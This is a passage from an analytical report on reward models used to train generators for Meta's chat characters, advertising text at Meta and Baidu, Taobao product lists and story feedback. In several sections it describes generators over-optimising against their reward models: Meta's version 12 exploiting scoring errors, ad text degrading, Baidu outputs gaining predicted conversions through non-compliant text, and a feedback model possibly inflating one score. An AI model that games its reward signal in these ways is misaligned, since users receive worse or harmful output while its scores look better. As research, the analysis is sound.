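The same problem can arise within a single training run, as the generator moves away from the replies that the reward model learned from. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) found that a generator improved faster when the reward model kept adapting to its current responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) periodically retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the current generator is likely to write. This worked better than the baseline methods on summaries and chatbot replies. The method needs no new labels, but it does need the probability that the original generator assigned to each response. Those probabilities would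 be difficult for Meta to get, because its pairs come from a pool of models and from prompts that rewrite replies.

Reward models don't always become outdated this fast. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge scored a small language model's answers while the model trained on questions with an answer key. Over 100 steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy. A reward model for character chat is likely to need new labels more often than one for such questions, because the right answer to a question stays the same however the generator words it, while whether a reply is engaging may depend on its wording and on what the character has said many times before.

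The prompts used in reinforcement learning also go out of date. Nie and colleagues trained one copy of the same starting model on conversations from the latest version's traffic and another on conversations from earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained on the newer conversations had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Training leaves the earlier turns unchanged and changes only the last reply, so old conversations contain turns that the current generator might never have written.

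### Noisy labels in training and in testing

Annotators often disagree about which reply is more engaging. To measure how this affects reward models, the team had three annotators judge each pair of replies in a sample of user traffic. It then trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the pairs on which all three agreed, all labels, including contradictory ones, and one random label per pair. It tested each model on unanimous pairs and on pairs with one random label.

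| Training data for the pointwise model | Accuracy on random single labels | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None of these pairs | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All labels | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

On unanimous pairs, training raised accuracy by about four percentage points with every version of the data. On single labels, two of the three trained models look no better than the one that had not trained on any of these pairs. The pattern is similar but weaker for the pairwise models, which gained five to six points on unanimous pairs and one and a half to two and a half on single labels.

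Contradictory labels do limited harm in training because they partly cancel. Suppose two annotators prefer reply A and one prefers B. Training on all three labels moves the scores towards a two-thirds probability that A wins, so A still scores higher, but by less than if all three had agreed. With one randomly chosen label per pair, the same happens on average over many similar pairs.

In a test, a label from the minority counts a correct prediction as a mistake. Let $a$ be the share of pairs on which the reward model agrees with the majority, and $q$ the probability that a randomly chosen label does. If the model's errors are unrelated to the label's, then

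$$\text{measured accuracy} = aq + (1-a)(1-q).$$

When annotators split two to one, $q$ is 2/3. Raising $a$ from 60% to 70% then raises measured accuracy only from 53.3% to 56.7%, a third of the actual improvement. A larger test set makes the measured accuracy more precise but doesn't correct this shrinkage.

For a team with a fixed budget, this suggests buying one label per pair for training and several per pair for testing. The evidence comes from one sample, and the unanimous training set was necessarily smaller than the others, so the loss of data may have offset the benefit of cleaner labels. Unanimous pairs also tend to be easy. The model that had not trained on this sample already got 66.8% of them right, and a test made only of such pairs reveals little about close choices. Agreement also doesn't remove a bias that all three annotators share, such as a liking for cheerful replies.

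### Scores from different conversations

Reinforcement learning is most useful on conversations that the current generator handles badly. One way to find them is to select the conversations with the lowest average reward scores. When Nie and colleagues tried this, longer conversations got systematically lower scores, and role-play and romantic conversations were overrepresented by a factor of four. Because Bradley-Terry scores have no common scale across prompts, these differences may reflect only length or style.

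The team's alternative was to have the generator write several replies to each prompt, then choose the prompts whose replies varied most in score. Suppose three replies in a long role-play score −1.1, −1.0 and −0.9, while three replies to a short question score 0.5, 2.0 and 3.5. The role-play has the lower average, but the question is more useful for training because its best reply scores much higher than its worst. The arbitrary amount added to all of a prompt's scores changes their average but not their variance. Scores can also vary widely because the reward model is uncertain, and variance alone doesn't show whether the replies really differ in quality.

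Rejection sampling still has the original problem because it uses a fixed threshold. If longer conversations score lower for no good reason, fewer of their best replies enter the training data.

### Emojis that the reward model never received

To test whether the generator was using too many emojis because the reward model scored them highly, the team removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

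Nie and colleagues attribute the emojis to the conversations used as prompts. Language models tend to copy the style of earlier turns, so a generator given messages full of emojis will add its own. But copying explains the emojis present at the start of training better than it explains why they more than doubled during it. Emojis may also accompany something the reward model could still detect, such as an excited tone, and become more common as training rewards that tone. Training on prompts without emojis would help separate the two explanations, but the paper reports no such run. Either way, hiding a feature from the reward model isn't enough to keep it from becoming more common.

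The team therefore monitors style by counting features such as reply length, lists, emojis and phrases like "I feel like". It compares the counts for chosen and rejected replies in both the annotators' data and the rejection samples, because training may exaggerate a feature that is much more common among chosen replies. The team repeats the counts after each stage of training to find where a habit began. A program that removed overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" from training examples and prompts reduced their use in live traffic by 60%.

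Some problems came from the reward model, which scored English replies higher even when users wrote in Hindi. The team collected extra comparisons to correct it and added examples to the generator's training data. On a set of difficult cases, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

### Version 12 and the 65% ceiling

Version 12, released on 25 November 2024, had the highest win rate of any release under the pointwise model, which scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from user traffic. Its win rate under the pairwise model was 66.8%. But on internal traffic, from testers and specialists working for Meta, its win rate was only 43.7%. In the live test, breadth rose by 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%.

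| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.38% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.73% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.09% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.12% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
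| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.41% | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the generator towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably. They also mention heavy emoji use, although their appendix shows emojis in 16.7% of version 12's replies, compared with 20.2% of version 10's. They set a ceiling of 65% for later win rates, with 60% as the ideal, and report that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the ceiling and did well.

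The paper's own figures contradict the 65% ceiling. Version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% and the largest gain in breadth of all eight releases, while version 11 had a win rate of 66.5% and raised depth by 18.2%. Both were among the most successful releases. The third release above 65% was the only failure, with a win rate of 70.7%. Elsewhere the paper mentions a limit of 70%, which fits the results better, but with a single failure almost any limit just below 70.7% would fit. Even if win rates had nothing to do with failure, there would be a one-in-eight chance that the failed release had the highest win rate.

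Among the other seven releases, those with higher win rates on user traffic also tended to have larger gains in breadth, with a correlation of about 0.85. Seven releases are too few to establish a rule, but the correlation suggests that a strict ceiling could lead the team to reject good releases. Some of the gains also have other causes. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, and the paper attributes that version's entire 1.7% gain in breadth to them. In version 10, characters began sending pictures without being asked.

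A large gap between the two win rates is a more plausible warning sign. Version 12's win rate was 27 points higher on user traffic than on internal traffic. The next largest gap was 11 points, for version 14. This evidence also comes from one failure, but there is a clear reason to expect the pattern, because a generator that has learned to exploit the reward model's errors on one kind of traffic may gain nothing on another. The gap would be stronger evidence if the two figures came from different reward models, but the paper is inconsistent about this. It describes them in one place as win rates on two kinds of traffic and in another as the results of models trained on those two kinds.

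The size of the failure is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for the fall in depth runs from about −5.6% to −0.2% and only just excludes zero. The stronger evidence of over-optimisation is that a generator with the highest predicted gain produced no measurable improvement. Ageing of the reward model doesn't obviously explain this. The reward model trained on data up to 18 November did better on the next batch than its predecessors had done on theirs, although the paper doesn't identify which reward model was used to train version 12.

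The recovery in version 13 does not show that the ceiling worked, because after version 12 the team also changed its annotation guidelines and its mix of training data to reduce emojis. Nie and colleagues cite the failure as a reason to keep user signal models out of reinforcement learning, which suggests that those models contributed to it.

The claim that seven of eight releases succeeded holds for each measure separately. Breadth fell only in version 8 and depth only in version 12, so six releases improved both. Four of these (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14) had statistically significant gains in both.

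*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends testing a generator with something other than the reward model that trained it. Before launch, Meta did this by asking people to compare each version with the previous one. They preferred the newer version 50% to 53% of the time, while the reward model's win rates were 54% to 58%. The reward model could still be right despite this gap, because a win rate is a poor measure of how much better the replies are. If the new reply scored 0.2 higher on every prompt, the reward model's win rate would be 100%, but the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people would choose the new reply only 55% of the time. Once the characters were public, the team used live tests as its independent check.

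### What breadth and depth leave out

Depth can fall even when total use rises, because it excludes people who don't use the characters. Suppose 50 people in the control group send 20 messages each. The new version gets the same use from 50 people and attracts ten more, who send two messages each. Total messages rise from 1,000 to 1,020, but depth falls from 20 to 17. Driving away occasional users would instead lower total messages and raise depth. Version 12 left breadth almost unchanged, so this probably doesn't explain its result. Depth is also an ordinary average, so a few people who chat for hours can strongly affect it. Chai reduced this problem by ignoring very long conversations.

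Seven days is too short to show whether people grow tired of a character or come to depend on one. Neither measure records whether someone enjoyed the conversation, regretted the time they spent or slept less. A long exchange adds to depth in the same way whether the character comforts a lonely person or makes that person feel guilty for leaving.

Harmful conversations also count as engagement. Nie and colleagues handle safety separately, with classifiers that block unsafe messages and replies, and with human testers who try to provoke bad behaviour before a release. Their appendix tracks refusals of harmless requests across all fifteen versions but gives no rate of harmful replies, so readers can't tell whether that rate changed as engagement rose.

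Meta has since restricted who can use the characters. Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, announced controls that would let parents turn off their teenagers' private chats with the characters. In January 2026 the company paused teenagers' access worldwide while it developed a version for them (Diallo, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*, 2026). Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026) links the pause to growing scrutiny of such products, including investigations by the Federal Trade Commission and the Texas attorney general.

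Kentucky is suing another company, Character.AI, over chatbots that it says encouraged users to starve and cut themselves. The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges* reports that the state accuses the company of putting engagement ahead of children's wellbeing. The circumstances of the chats quoted in the allegations are unclear, but if a user answered such a message, a model trained to predict whether people continue would count the message as a success.

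## Advertisements and product lists scored by clicks and sales

Jeong's team had no ratings of the film pitches it wanted to score. Companies that sell advertising or products usually have far more data, because they record what people see, click and buy. Jiang and colleagues used click records to train AdLlama, the generator in Facebook's advertising-text tool. Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform, uses clicks and purchases to score lists of products. But companies mostly collect these records in the course of business, not to compare texts fairly, so a high click rate may reflect who saw a text, or when, as much as what it said.

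### How past advertisements become pairs

AdLlama's pairs came from a Meta feature that lets advertisers enter several versions of the text for one advertisement while the image, title and targeting criteria stay the same. Jiang and colleagues kept only English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters. If one of the bookshop's texts drew 90 clicks from 3,000 views (3.0%) and another drew 96 from 4,000 (2.4%), the Bradley-Terry loss would train the reward model to score the first text higher, because it has the higher click rate despite drawing fewer clicks. Both texts share the same image and kind of business, so those can't explain the difference in click rates.

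### Who saw each text

The two texts in a pair may still have reached different people. The targeting criteria only define who may see an advertisement. Within that group, Meta's feature automatically tests the versions and optimises for the one that engages people most, so it doesn't simply split the views at random.

Suppose two texts are equally good, and frequent clickers click on either one 4% of the time while everyone else does so 1% of the time. If half of the first text's viewers are frequent clickers, its click-through rate is 2.5%. If only a fifth of the second text's viewers are, its rate is 1.6%. The first text would be scored as better, and more views would make this misleading result look more certain.

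Timing can have the same effect, for example if one text gets most of its views just before a holiday. A text with a few unlucky early results may get too few later views to recover. If it never reaches the minimum of 2,000 views, it is left out of the data, so the pairs may be missing some of the clearest failures.

Jiang and colleagues don't estimate the size of these effects, but they point out that a click-through rate summarises how a text interacts with both the delivery system and Facebook's users. This partly justifies the labels, since new advertisements go through the same delivery system. If that system reliably shows a certain kind of text to receptive readers, the advertiser benefits. The labels are misleading when a text got more clicks because of an accident of delivery that won't recur for similar texts.

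### How many views a label needs

Suppose two texts have had 1,000 views each, and one drew 10 clicks and the other 14. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two click-through rates and $n$ for the number of views of each text, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

The standard error of the difference is about 0.49 percentage points, so the gap of 0.4 points is 0.8 standard errors. Two equally good texts would show a gap at least this large about 40% of the time. With the same rates on 100,000 views each, the gap is about 8 standard errors, and chance is not a plausible explanation. A simple pair label is the same in both cases because it records which text won but not how certain the win was.

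A minimum of 2,000 views removes the worst of this noise, but it is too few to rank texts of similar quality reliably. If two texts have true rates of 3.0% and 3.2%, the better one will have the higher recorded rate about 64% of the time with 2,000 views each, and about 88% of the time with 20,000.

Noise of this kind may explain part of the reward model's low accuracy of 57%. The formula for annotators' disagreements about character chat applies here too. If every label were right 64% of the time, a reward model that ordered 75% of the pairs correctly would have a measured accuracy of 57%. The reward model's true accuracy is probably below 75%, since many texts had more than the minimum number of views and so had more reliable labels. Confounding can raise measured accuracy, because a reward model scores higher if it predicts which texts the delivery system shows to frequent clickers.

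### Training the generator and testing it

Jiang and colleagues started with a generator that had learned to imitate curated advertisements. They trained it on the reward model's scores with proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the generator. The scores rose reliably, but after a certain number of steps the text became irrelevant or repetitive. To choose a version from before the text degraded, the team monitored training with a second reward model, fitted to a different part of the data, and had people compare a small number of texts. The second reward model would still share any bias present in all the training data, as with the two reward models for character chat.

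In the ten-week A/B test against the imitation model, advertisers created about 640,000 variations of their advertisements. The 6.7% gain in click-through rate (p = 0.0296) was from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% interval for the gain of about 0.7% to 13%. Without adjusting for advertisers' past performance and other characteristics, the rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a gain of 13%. The gain is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

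Better sentences may not account for all of the 6.7% gain in clicks. Advertisers with AdLlama created about as many advertisements as the other group but more variations of them, an average of 19.9 compared with 16.8. Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing variations more often, and a set of five is more likely to include a good one than a set of three, even if the average text is no better. The two groups' advertisements also competed for the same readers, so some of the extra clicks may have come at the expense of other advertisers, and total clicks might rise by less than 6.7% if every advertiser used AdLlama.

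The test measured clicks, views and what the advertisers created, but not purchases, the accuracy of the text or readers' satisfaction. Accuracy was a known concern, because the curated examples written by a larger language model contained more invented claims than those written by people. A false claim about a discount could well attract clicks. Advertisers had to select each variation before it ran, which offers some protection if they read the text carefully.

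### Labels from randomised tests

Another Meta team removed the delivery problem by using only past experiments that had assigned texts to people at random. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) fitted a small reward model to pairs of texts from the same experiment and used it to guide a general language model, which they did not retrain. The language model wrote five versions of a text, the reward model ranked them, and the language model used the ranking to write five more. After human review, the best versions went into a live test.

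The largest test compared 50 texts for a promotional email, 10 by people and 40 by the language model, on 5.1 million recipients. The best generated text had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human one, but the text that the reward model scored highest finished 43rd, below the average human text. The reward model's top 30 contained five of the six generated texts that beat the best human one, but a random ordering would do at least that well about one time in five. The reward model had already been used to select the generated texts, which makes them harder to tell apart. Even so, randomised labels did not make its scores accurate enough to identify the best text.

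It is hard to tell from the 45.1% gain how much the reward model contributed. The test included no texts that the language model had written without the reward model's guidance, and the best of 40 texts has an advantage over the best of 10. At most half of the generated texts beat the average human one, so a large part of the benefit came from trying many texts and measuring the results.

In a separate check, Lee and colleagues also found signs of over-optimisation. A second round of rewriting raised the average gain from 0.317 to 0.330 as measured by the reward model that guided the rewriting, but lowered it from 0.355 to 0.221 as measured by a reward model fitted to other experiments.

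### From clicks to purchases

An advertisement that gets more clicks may sell less. Suppose a bookshop shows two advertisements 100,000 times each. "Everything half price" gets clicks from 4% of viewers, and 1% of those who click buy a book, so it brings in 4,000 clicks and 40 sales. A plainer text gets clicks from 3%, and 2% of them buy, so it brings in 3,000 clicks and 60 sales. Labels based on clicks would rank the first text higher, although the second sells more books.

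The same numbers show why Jiang and colleagues settled for clicks. The difference in clicks is about 12 standard errors, but the difference in sales is only about 2. At the minimum of 2,000 views, the plainer text would sell about one book on average.

A reward model can reduce this problem by learning from many advertisements at once. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Baidu, the Chinese search company, that rewards advertising text for its predicted conversion rate. A conversion is an action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase. The rate here is the share of views that lead to a click and then a conversion. The predictor takes the user's search, information about the advertisement and the advertising text as input, and learns to predict clicks and conversions together.

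Wang and colleagues added the parts of the reward one at a time. They first rewarded the generator only for correct length and format. Adding the conversion reward raised the predicted conversion rate from 0.128% to 0.450%, but a score for correctness, relevance and compliance fell from 0.881 to 0.658. When they also rewarded variety and these three qualities, the score rose to 0.935 and predicted conversion fell to 0.184%. Most of the predicted gain had therefore come from text that was repetitive, inaccurate, irrelevant or in breach of the rules, or from the predictor overrating such text.

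In a live test, the full system raised the actual conversion rate by 9.19% over an older production model. A model trained only to imitate good advertisements had raised it by 5.25%. If the two figures are comparable, the reward-trained system's conversion rate was about 3.7% higher than the imitation model's, but the paper gives no margins of error.

### How Taobao scores a product list

Taobao's recommender gathers candidate products from several sources, then ranks them in stages to produce the list a shopper sees. *MARS Technical Report* (MARS team, 2026) describes a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that chooses the recommender's settings for each shopper, including which sources to use and how much weight to give predicted clicks, predicted purchases and price. The language model never picks individual products. The team scores its settings by running the recommender with them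 and scoring the resulting list.

The team uses two scores. The first is a formula that compares the top ten products with what the shopper clicked, added to the cart or bought anywhere on Taobao in the next two days:

$$S = 0.75\,\text{hits} + 0.15\,\text{ranking} + 0.10\,\text{sales}.$$

The first term measures how much of this later activity the list matched, with credit for similar products and categories. The second is higher when the matching products are near the top of the list, and the third depends on the amount spent on matching purchases. Each term ranges from 0 to 1. The team set the weights, so the formula has no fitted parameters.

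The formula can score a list the shopper never saw, but it can't show how the shopper would have reacted to that list. If someone bought a kettle after seeing it in the displayed list, another list gets credit for including a kettle. It gets no credit for including a lamp the shopper would have loved but never saw.

Because activity is sparse, the formula gave 26% of sampled settings a score of zero, and for 52% of requests it gave every sampled setting the same score. The final stage of training compares eight settings for each request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When all eight tie, the language model learns nothing from the request.

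The team therefore trained a reward model for this stage. It takes as input the shopper's history, the whole list and the existing recommender's predictions. For each product, it estimates the probability that the shopper will click on it and the probability that they will buy it if they click. The team fits both estimates to two months of records using binary cross-entropy. Adding up the click probabilities gives the expected number of clicks for the list. Multiplying each product's two probabilities before adding gives expected purchases, and multiplying by price as well gives expected sales. The team puts these three totals on a common scale, and the final score is their weighted sum.

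| Product | Click | Purchase after click | Price | Expected purchases | Expected sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 10% | 5% | 100 yuan | 0.005 | 0.5 yuan |
| Headphones | 4% | 10% | 500 yuan | 0.004 | 2 yuan |

In this invented example, the kettle gets more clicks and purchases, but the headphones' expected sales are four times as high. The weights determine which product adds more to the list's score.

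### How well each score was checked

With the reward model, only 0.06% of settings scored zero and ties almost disappeared. This makes training possible, but it isn't evidence that the scores are accurate, because a model that returned random numbers would also rarely produce a tie.

On later records, the reward model had an AUROC of 0.76 for clicks and 0.81 for purchases. As with heart reactions, these figures may partly reflect the context, which here is how likely each shopper is to buy regardless of what the list contains. The MARS team leaves it to future work to check how well the model ranks lists for the same request and whether its scores agree with live results.

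The team also reran the recommender on stored requests and got exactly the same list 92.5% of the time. This supports the method for producing the lists but does not measure how shoppers would respond to them. The report gives no comparable accuracy figure for the formula, and describes it as a proxy that does not measure the effect of showing a list.

The best evidence on the two scores is a live comparison of language models trained with each. The table shows this comparison alongside other tests in two sections of Taobao, Baiyibutie (subsidised products) and Miaosha (flash sales). The purchase rate is the share of people shown recommendations who bought something.

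| Comparison | Baiyibutie: purchase rate / sales | Miaosha: purchase rate / sales |
|---|---|---|
| Full system against existing settings | +5.22% / +7.34% | +3.88% / +4.83% |
| System before the final training stage, against existing settings | +4.80% / +5.32% | +1.66% / +3.08% |
| Learned reward against formula | +2.30% / −0.74% | +0.87% / +0.68% |

Only the last row isolates the choice of reward, and the team gives no margins of error for it. If the margins are similar to those in the full system's test, the higher purchase rate in Baiyibutie is clearly real, but the lower sales figure and the higher purchase rate in Miaosha could be due to chance.

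The reported gains of 5.22% and 7.34% also depend on parts of the system other than the reward model. Much of the improvement in Baiyibutie came before the learned reward was used in training. In one early test, advice from Taobao's engineers in the language model's prompt mattered even more. Compared with the existing settings, the Miaosha purchase rate was 27% lower without the advice and 0.2% higher with it.

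The results for Baiyibutie suggest that training on the formula could do harm. If the separate tests are comparable, a final stage trained on the formula would have reduced the gain in purchase rate over the existing settings from 4.8% to about 2.9%. Sales would have been about 8.1% higher than with the existing settings, slightly more than with the learned reward. The formula may have led the system towards fewer but larger purchases.

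### Whose objective the score represents

Taobao benefits from higher total sales from any seller, while each seller wants people to buy its own products. A shopper may want the cheapest suitable kettle, or may only be browsing. If two products are equally likely to sell, the expected-sales part of the learned reward favours the more expensive one. Neither score includes a term for returned goods, regret or money saved.

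To save computing power, MARS also sends about 20% of requests through a shorter process with fewer ranking stages, mainly when a visitor seems to be passing through or interested only in promotions. Taobao may lose few sales this way, but the report doesn't show separately whether those visitors got worse recommendations.

With AdLlama, advertisers have more say than readers. They can reject a variation before it runs, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that a future reward could include how likely advertisers are to select a text. Readers can only click or not, so a click on an exaggerated offer counts as a success even if the reader leaves disappointed. If a reader learns all they need from the advertisement and doesn't click, that counts as a failure.

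Baidu's system gives readers some protection by penalising false and exaggerated claims. In an automatic compliance check, 94% of its texts passed, compared with 83% of the imitation model's. But a text that complies with every rule can still be useless to the person who searched, and the only part of the reward related to usefulness is a score for relevance to the advertised product or service.

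## Feedback on fiction scored by human ratings

When a language model comments on a writer's draft, no click or purchase shows whether the comments helped, so developers have to ask people to rate them. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) fitted three small reward models to such ratings, used them to train a feedback generator, and compared the reward models with prompted judges.

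### Splitting "constructive" into three questions

Two people rating how constructive a comment is may have different qualities in mind, so Stahl and colleagues replaced "constructive" with three criteria. Priority is whether the comment addresses the story's biggest problem, specificity is whether it fits only this story, and actionability is whether following it would improve the story.

They took their labels from Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, a Google DeepMind study of 1,920 feedback texts by eight language models. Each text's label is the average of ratings by three of the study's 64 annotators. The stories averaged only 62 words, and three quarters of them had deliberate flaws, such as a missing sentence or two sentences in the wrong order.

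| Criterion | Question for the annotators | Value of each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Does the feedback capture the story's biggest problem? | Yes: 1. No, or no big problem in the story: 0 |
| Specificity | Is it about this story, or could it apply to others? | This story: 1. Others: 0 |
| Actionability | Does it address a weakness in the story? | All comments correct: 1. Some: 0.5. None: 0 |

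Rashkin and colleagues called the third quality correctness, which fits their question better. The comment "The ending is weak" could get the top score for correctness if the ending is weak, even though it doesn't tell the writer how to fix it.

The priority label is also flawed because a long list of comments has more chances to succeed than a single comment. Feedback gets full marks if any comment in it would fix the story's biggest problem, since the instructions let annotators ignore the rest. Feedback from prompts for bulleted lists averaged about 0.70 on this question, compared with 0.44 for feedback from a prompt to find the one problem in the story. Feedback on a story with no big problem gets 0, even if the feedback is sensible.

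### Fitting the three scorers

Each scorer starts from ModernBERT-large, a language model of about 400 million parameters that reads text but doesn't generate it. The team gave it a single output, clipped to between 0 and 1. The scorer reads the story followed by the feedback and predicts the average rating.

The paper doesn't name the loss, though squared error is usual for ratings. The preference for correct ranking came from how the team chose the training settings. It ran 20 trials with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings, and looked for the highest Pearson correlation between scores $r_i$ and human ratings $s_i$:

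$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}.$$

Suppose three feedback texts have ratings of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. One scorer gives them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and another gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. The second scorer has a smaller mean squared error (0.027, compared with 0.037) but puts the first two texts in the wrong order. Its correlation with the ratings is 0.76, while the first scorer's is 1, so someone selecting for the highest correlation would choose the first. Pearson correlation depends on how close the relationship is to a straight line, as well as on ranking.

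This choice suits how the team trained its generators. As in the last stage of Taobao's training, the generator learns from how eight outputs for the same input compare, so a scorer that rates every output too high by the same amount does no harm.

### How strong the correlations are

Stahl and colleagues compared each scorer with two baselines. One draws a random score, and the other always predicts the average rating in the training data.

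| Criterion | Mean squared error: random / average / scorer | Correlation: random / average / scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | 0.197 / 0.128 / 0.092 | 0.100 / 0.075 / 0.537 |
| Specificity | 0.332 / 0.120 / 0.031 | −0.096 / 0.036 / 0.865 |
| Actionability | 0.213 / 0.100 / 0.058 | 0.008 / 0.031 / 0.651 |

(A single constant prediction has no defined correlation, so the small values for the second baseline are hard to interpret.)

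All three scorers clearly beat the baselines, but only the specificity scorer is accurate in absolute terms. The scores account for 75% of the variation in ratings for specificity, 42% for actionability and 29% for priority (the squares of the correlations). The priority scorer's typical error is 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because annotators disagreed, even a perfect scorer would probably reach a correlation of only about 0.8 for priority and 0.9 for specificity.

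As with the heart reactions, the specificity result may overstate how useful the scorer is in training. The rated texts came from models whose average specificity ranged from 0.29 for the weakest to 0.95 for the best, so a scorer can do well by recognising feedback from a weak model. The paper reports no test on several texts by the same model about the same story.

The correlations fell when five new readers rated 600 feedback texts that four generators had written about three sets of stories. The fall could have several causes, because the readers used a scale from 1 to 5 and answered differently worded questions, and two of the generators had been trained to raise the scores. Stahl and colleagues also correlated these ratings with the majority verdicts of three prompted language models, each with 27 to 72 billion parameters, which compared the feedback texts in pairs.

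| Readers' rating | Correlation with trained scorer | Correlation with prompted judges |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Specificity | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Actionability | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Overall constructiveness | 0.43 | 0.38 |

The scorers' large leads on specificity and actionability come from an uneven comparison, because each scorer had learned one criterion while the judges gave a single verdict on which text was better overall. The last row is a fairer comparison, and the gap there is small. If scores and ratings followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.43 would mean picking the better-rated of two random texts about 64% of the time, compared with 62% for a correlation of 0.38. The judges were models from 2024, and current ones might do better.

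The priority scorer may not measure priority very well. Its scores correlated slightly more with the readers' ratings for specificity (0.37) than with their ratings for priority (0.35).

### What readers thought after training

The five readers were all native English speakers with experience of writing or editing. Their ratings were used both to check the scorers and to measure whether training improved the feedback. The generator was Gemma, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, and the full reward was the plain average of the three scores.

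| Generator | Priority | Specificity | Actionability | Constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma before training | 4.23 | 4.81 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| Trained on all three scores | 4.24 | 4.85 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| Trained on actionability only | 4.45 | 4.90 | 4.11 | 4.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | 3.61 | 4.40 | 3.59 | 3.19 |

Both trained versions were significantly more constructive than the original, but the simpler reward worked better on every criterion, including priority. On the short stories, training on all three scores raised the average priority score from 0.67 to 0.93. This rise made up about 60% of the increase in total reward, yet readers saw almost no change in priority. The three scores had equal weights, so the priority scorer had the most influence because its scores had the most room to rise, even though it was the least reliable. The generator may have learned to raise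 its priority score by covering more possible problems, though the paper doesn't test this.

Stahl and colleagues conclude that actionability is the main driver of constructiveness. The two were closely related in the readers' ratings, with a Kendall correlation (a measure of agreement in ranking) of 0.56. But the guidelines told readers to consider the other three criteria when rating constructiveness, so some correlation was inevitable. Part of the benefit may also have come from fewer wrong comments rather than clearer advice, because the scorer learned from the question about correct comments.

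None of the three scores directly penalises false statements about a story. The feedback was also judged only by readers' opinions. No writer used it to revise a story, so the study can't show whether the stories would have improved.

### Reward models that write out their reasoning

Stahl's scorers return only a number, but a reward model can also learn to apply a rubric, a written guide to scoring, and explain its score. In *MUSE*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained one to assess a language model that simulates Chinese-speaking chatbot users. The reward model, built on Qwen3-8B, reads the simulated user's profile, the conversation and the latest message. It gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for how human the message sounds, how well it fits the profile and whether it makes sense in the conversation.

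Experts supplied scores and written reasons, which the reward model first learned to imitate. A second stage used reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on the distance between the model's score $\hat{s}$ and the expert's score $s^*$:

$$R = 1-|\hat{s}-s^*|.$$

If the expert gave 1, a score of 0.5 earns half the reward and a score of 0 earns nothing. Rewarding only exact matches would treat both errors the same.

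The untrained Qwen3-8B matched the expert's exact score 43.4% of the time. Imitation raised this to 81.6%, and reinforcement learning to 83.3%. When the model gave scores without reasoning, it reached 79.3% after imitation and 80.8% after reinforcement learning. Reasoning added a little over two points, compared with about 36 from training the model to give a score alone, though Liu and colleagues call the reasoning essential.

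In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict which of two stories, written for the same prompt on a Reddit forum, got more upvotes. The best trained models were right on 78% of 2,480 test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best prompted judge they tried, reached 73%, and smaller open models reached 56% to 60%. Training a model to write out its reasoning before choosing lowered accuracy to 72%.

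The two results may differ because their reasoning came from different sources. The *MUSE* model learned from experts who applied the same rubric to each message. In *LitBench*, GPT-4.1 wrote explanations for readers' votes, and those explanations may have had little to do with why the readers liked a story.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, argue that a reward model with only two possible verdicts can easily reach the right one through bad reasoning, and that training then reinforces the reasoning too. They used 12,000 pairs with human critiques to train a second model, which lists the points a good critique should cover and checks the reward model's critique against them. With $m$ points covered correctly, $u$ omitted and $e$ misstated, the critique's grade is

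$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}.$$

A critique with three correct points, one omission and one mistake gets 6/9, or 0.67. The grade adds to the reward only when the verdict is right, so a persuasive critique can't make up for a wrong verdict. The method also used 48,000 pairs without critiques. Li and colleagues report that it outperformed comparable training methods on seven benchmarks, including *LitBench*.

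### Choosing between a trained scorer and a prompted judge

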